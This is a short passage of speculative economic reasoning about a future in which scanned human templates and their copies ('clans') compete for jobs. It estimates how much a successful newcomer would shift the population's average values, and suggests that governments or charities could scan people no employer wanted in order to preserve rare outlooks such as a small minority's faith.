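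A successful newcomer could still change values abruptly. With a correlation of 0.2 between a value and output, two successive winners would typically differ on that value by about 1.4 standard deviations, in either direction. The population's average would move by that full amount if the newcomer's clan took every job, but by only about 0.014 standard deviations if it took over one of a hundred equal trades.

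A government or charity could also scan people whom no employer wanted. One scan would be enough to add an outlook that a thousand random templates would probably lack, such as the faith of a very small religious minority.
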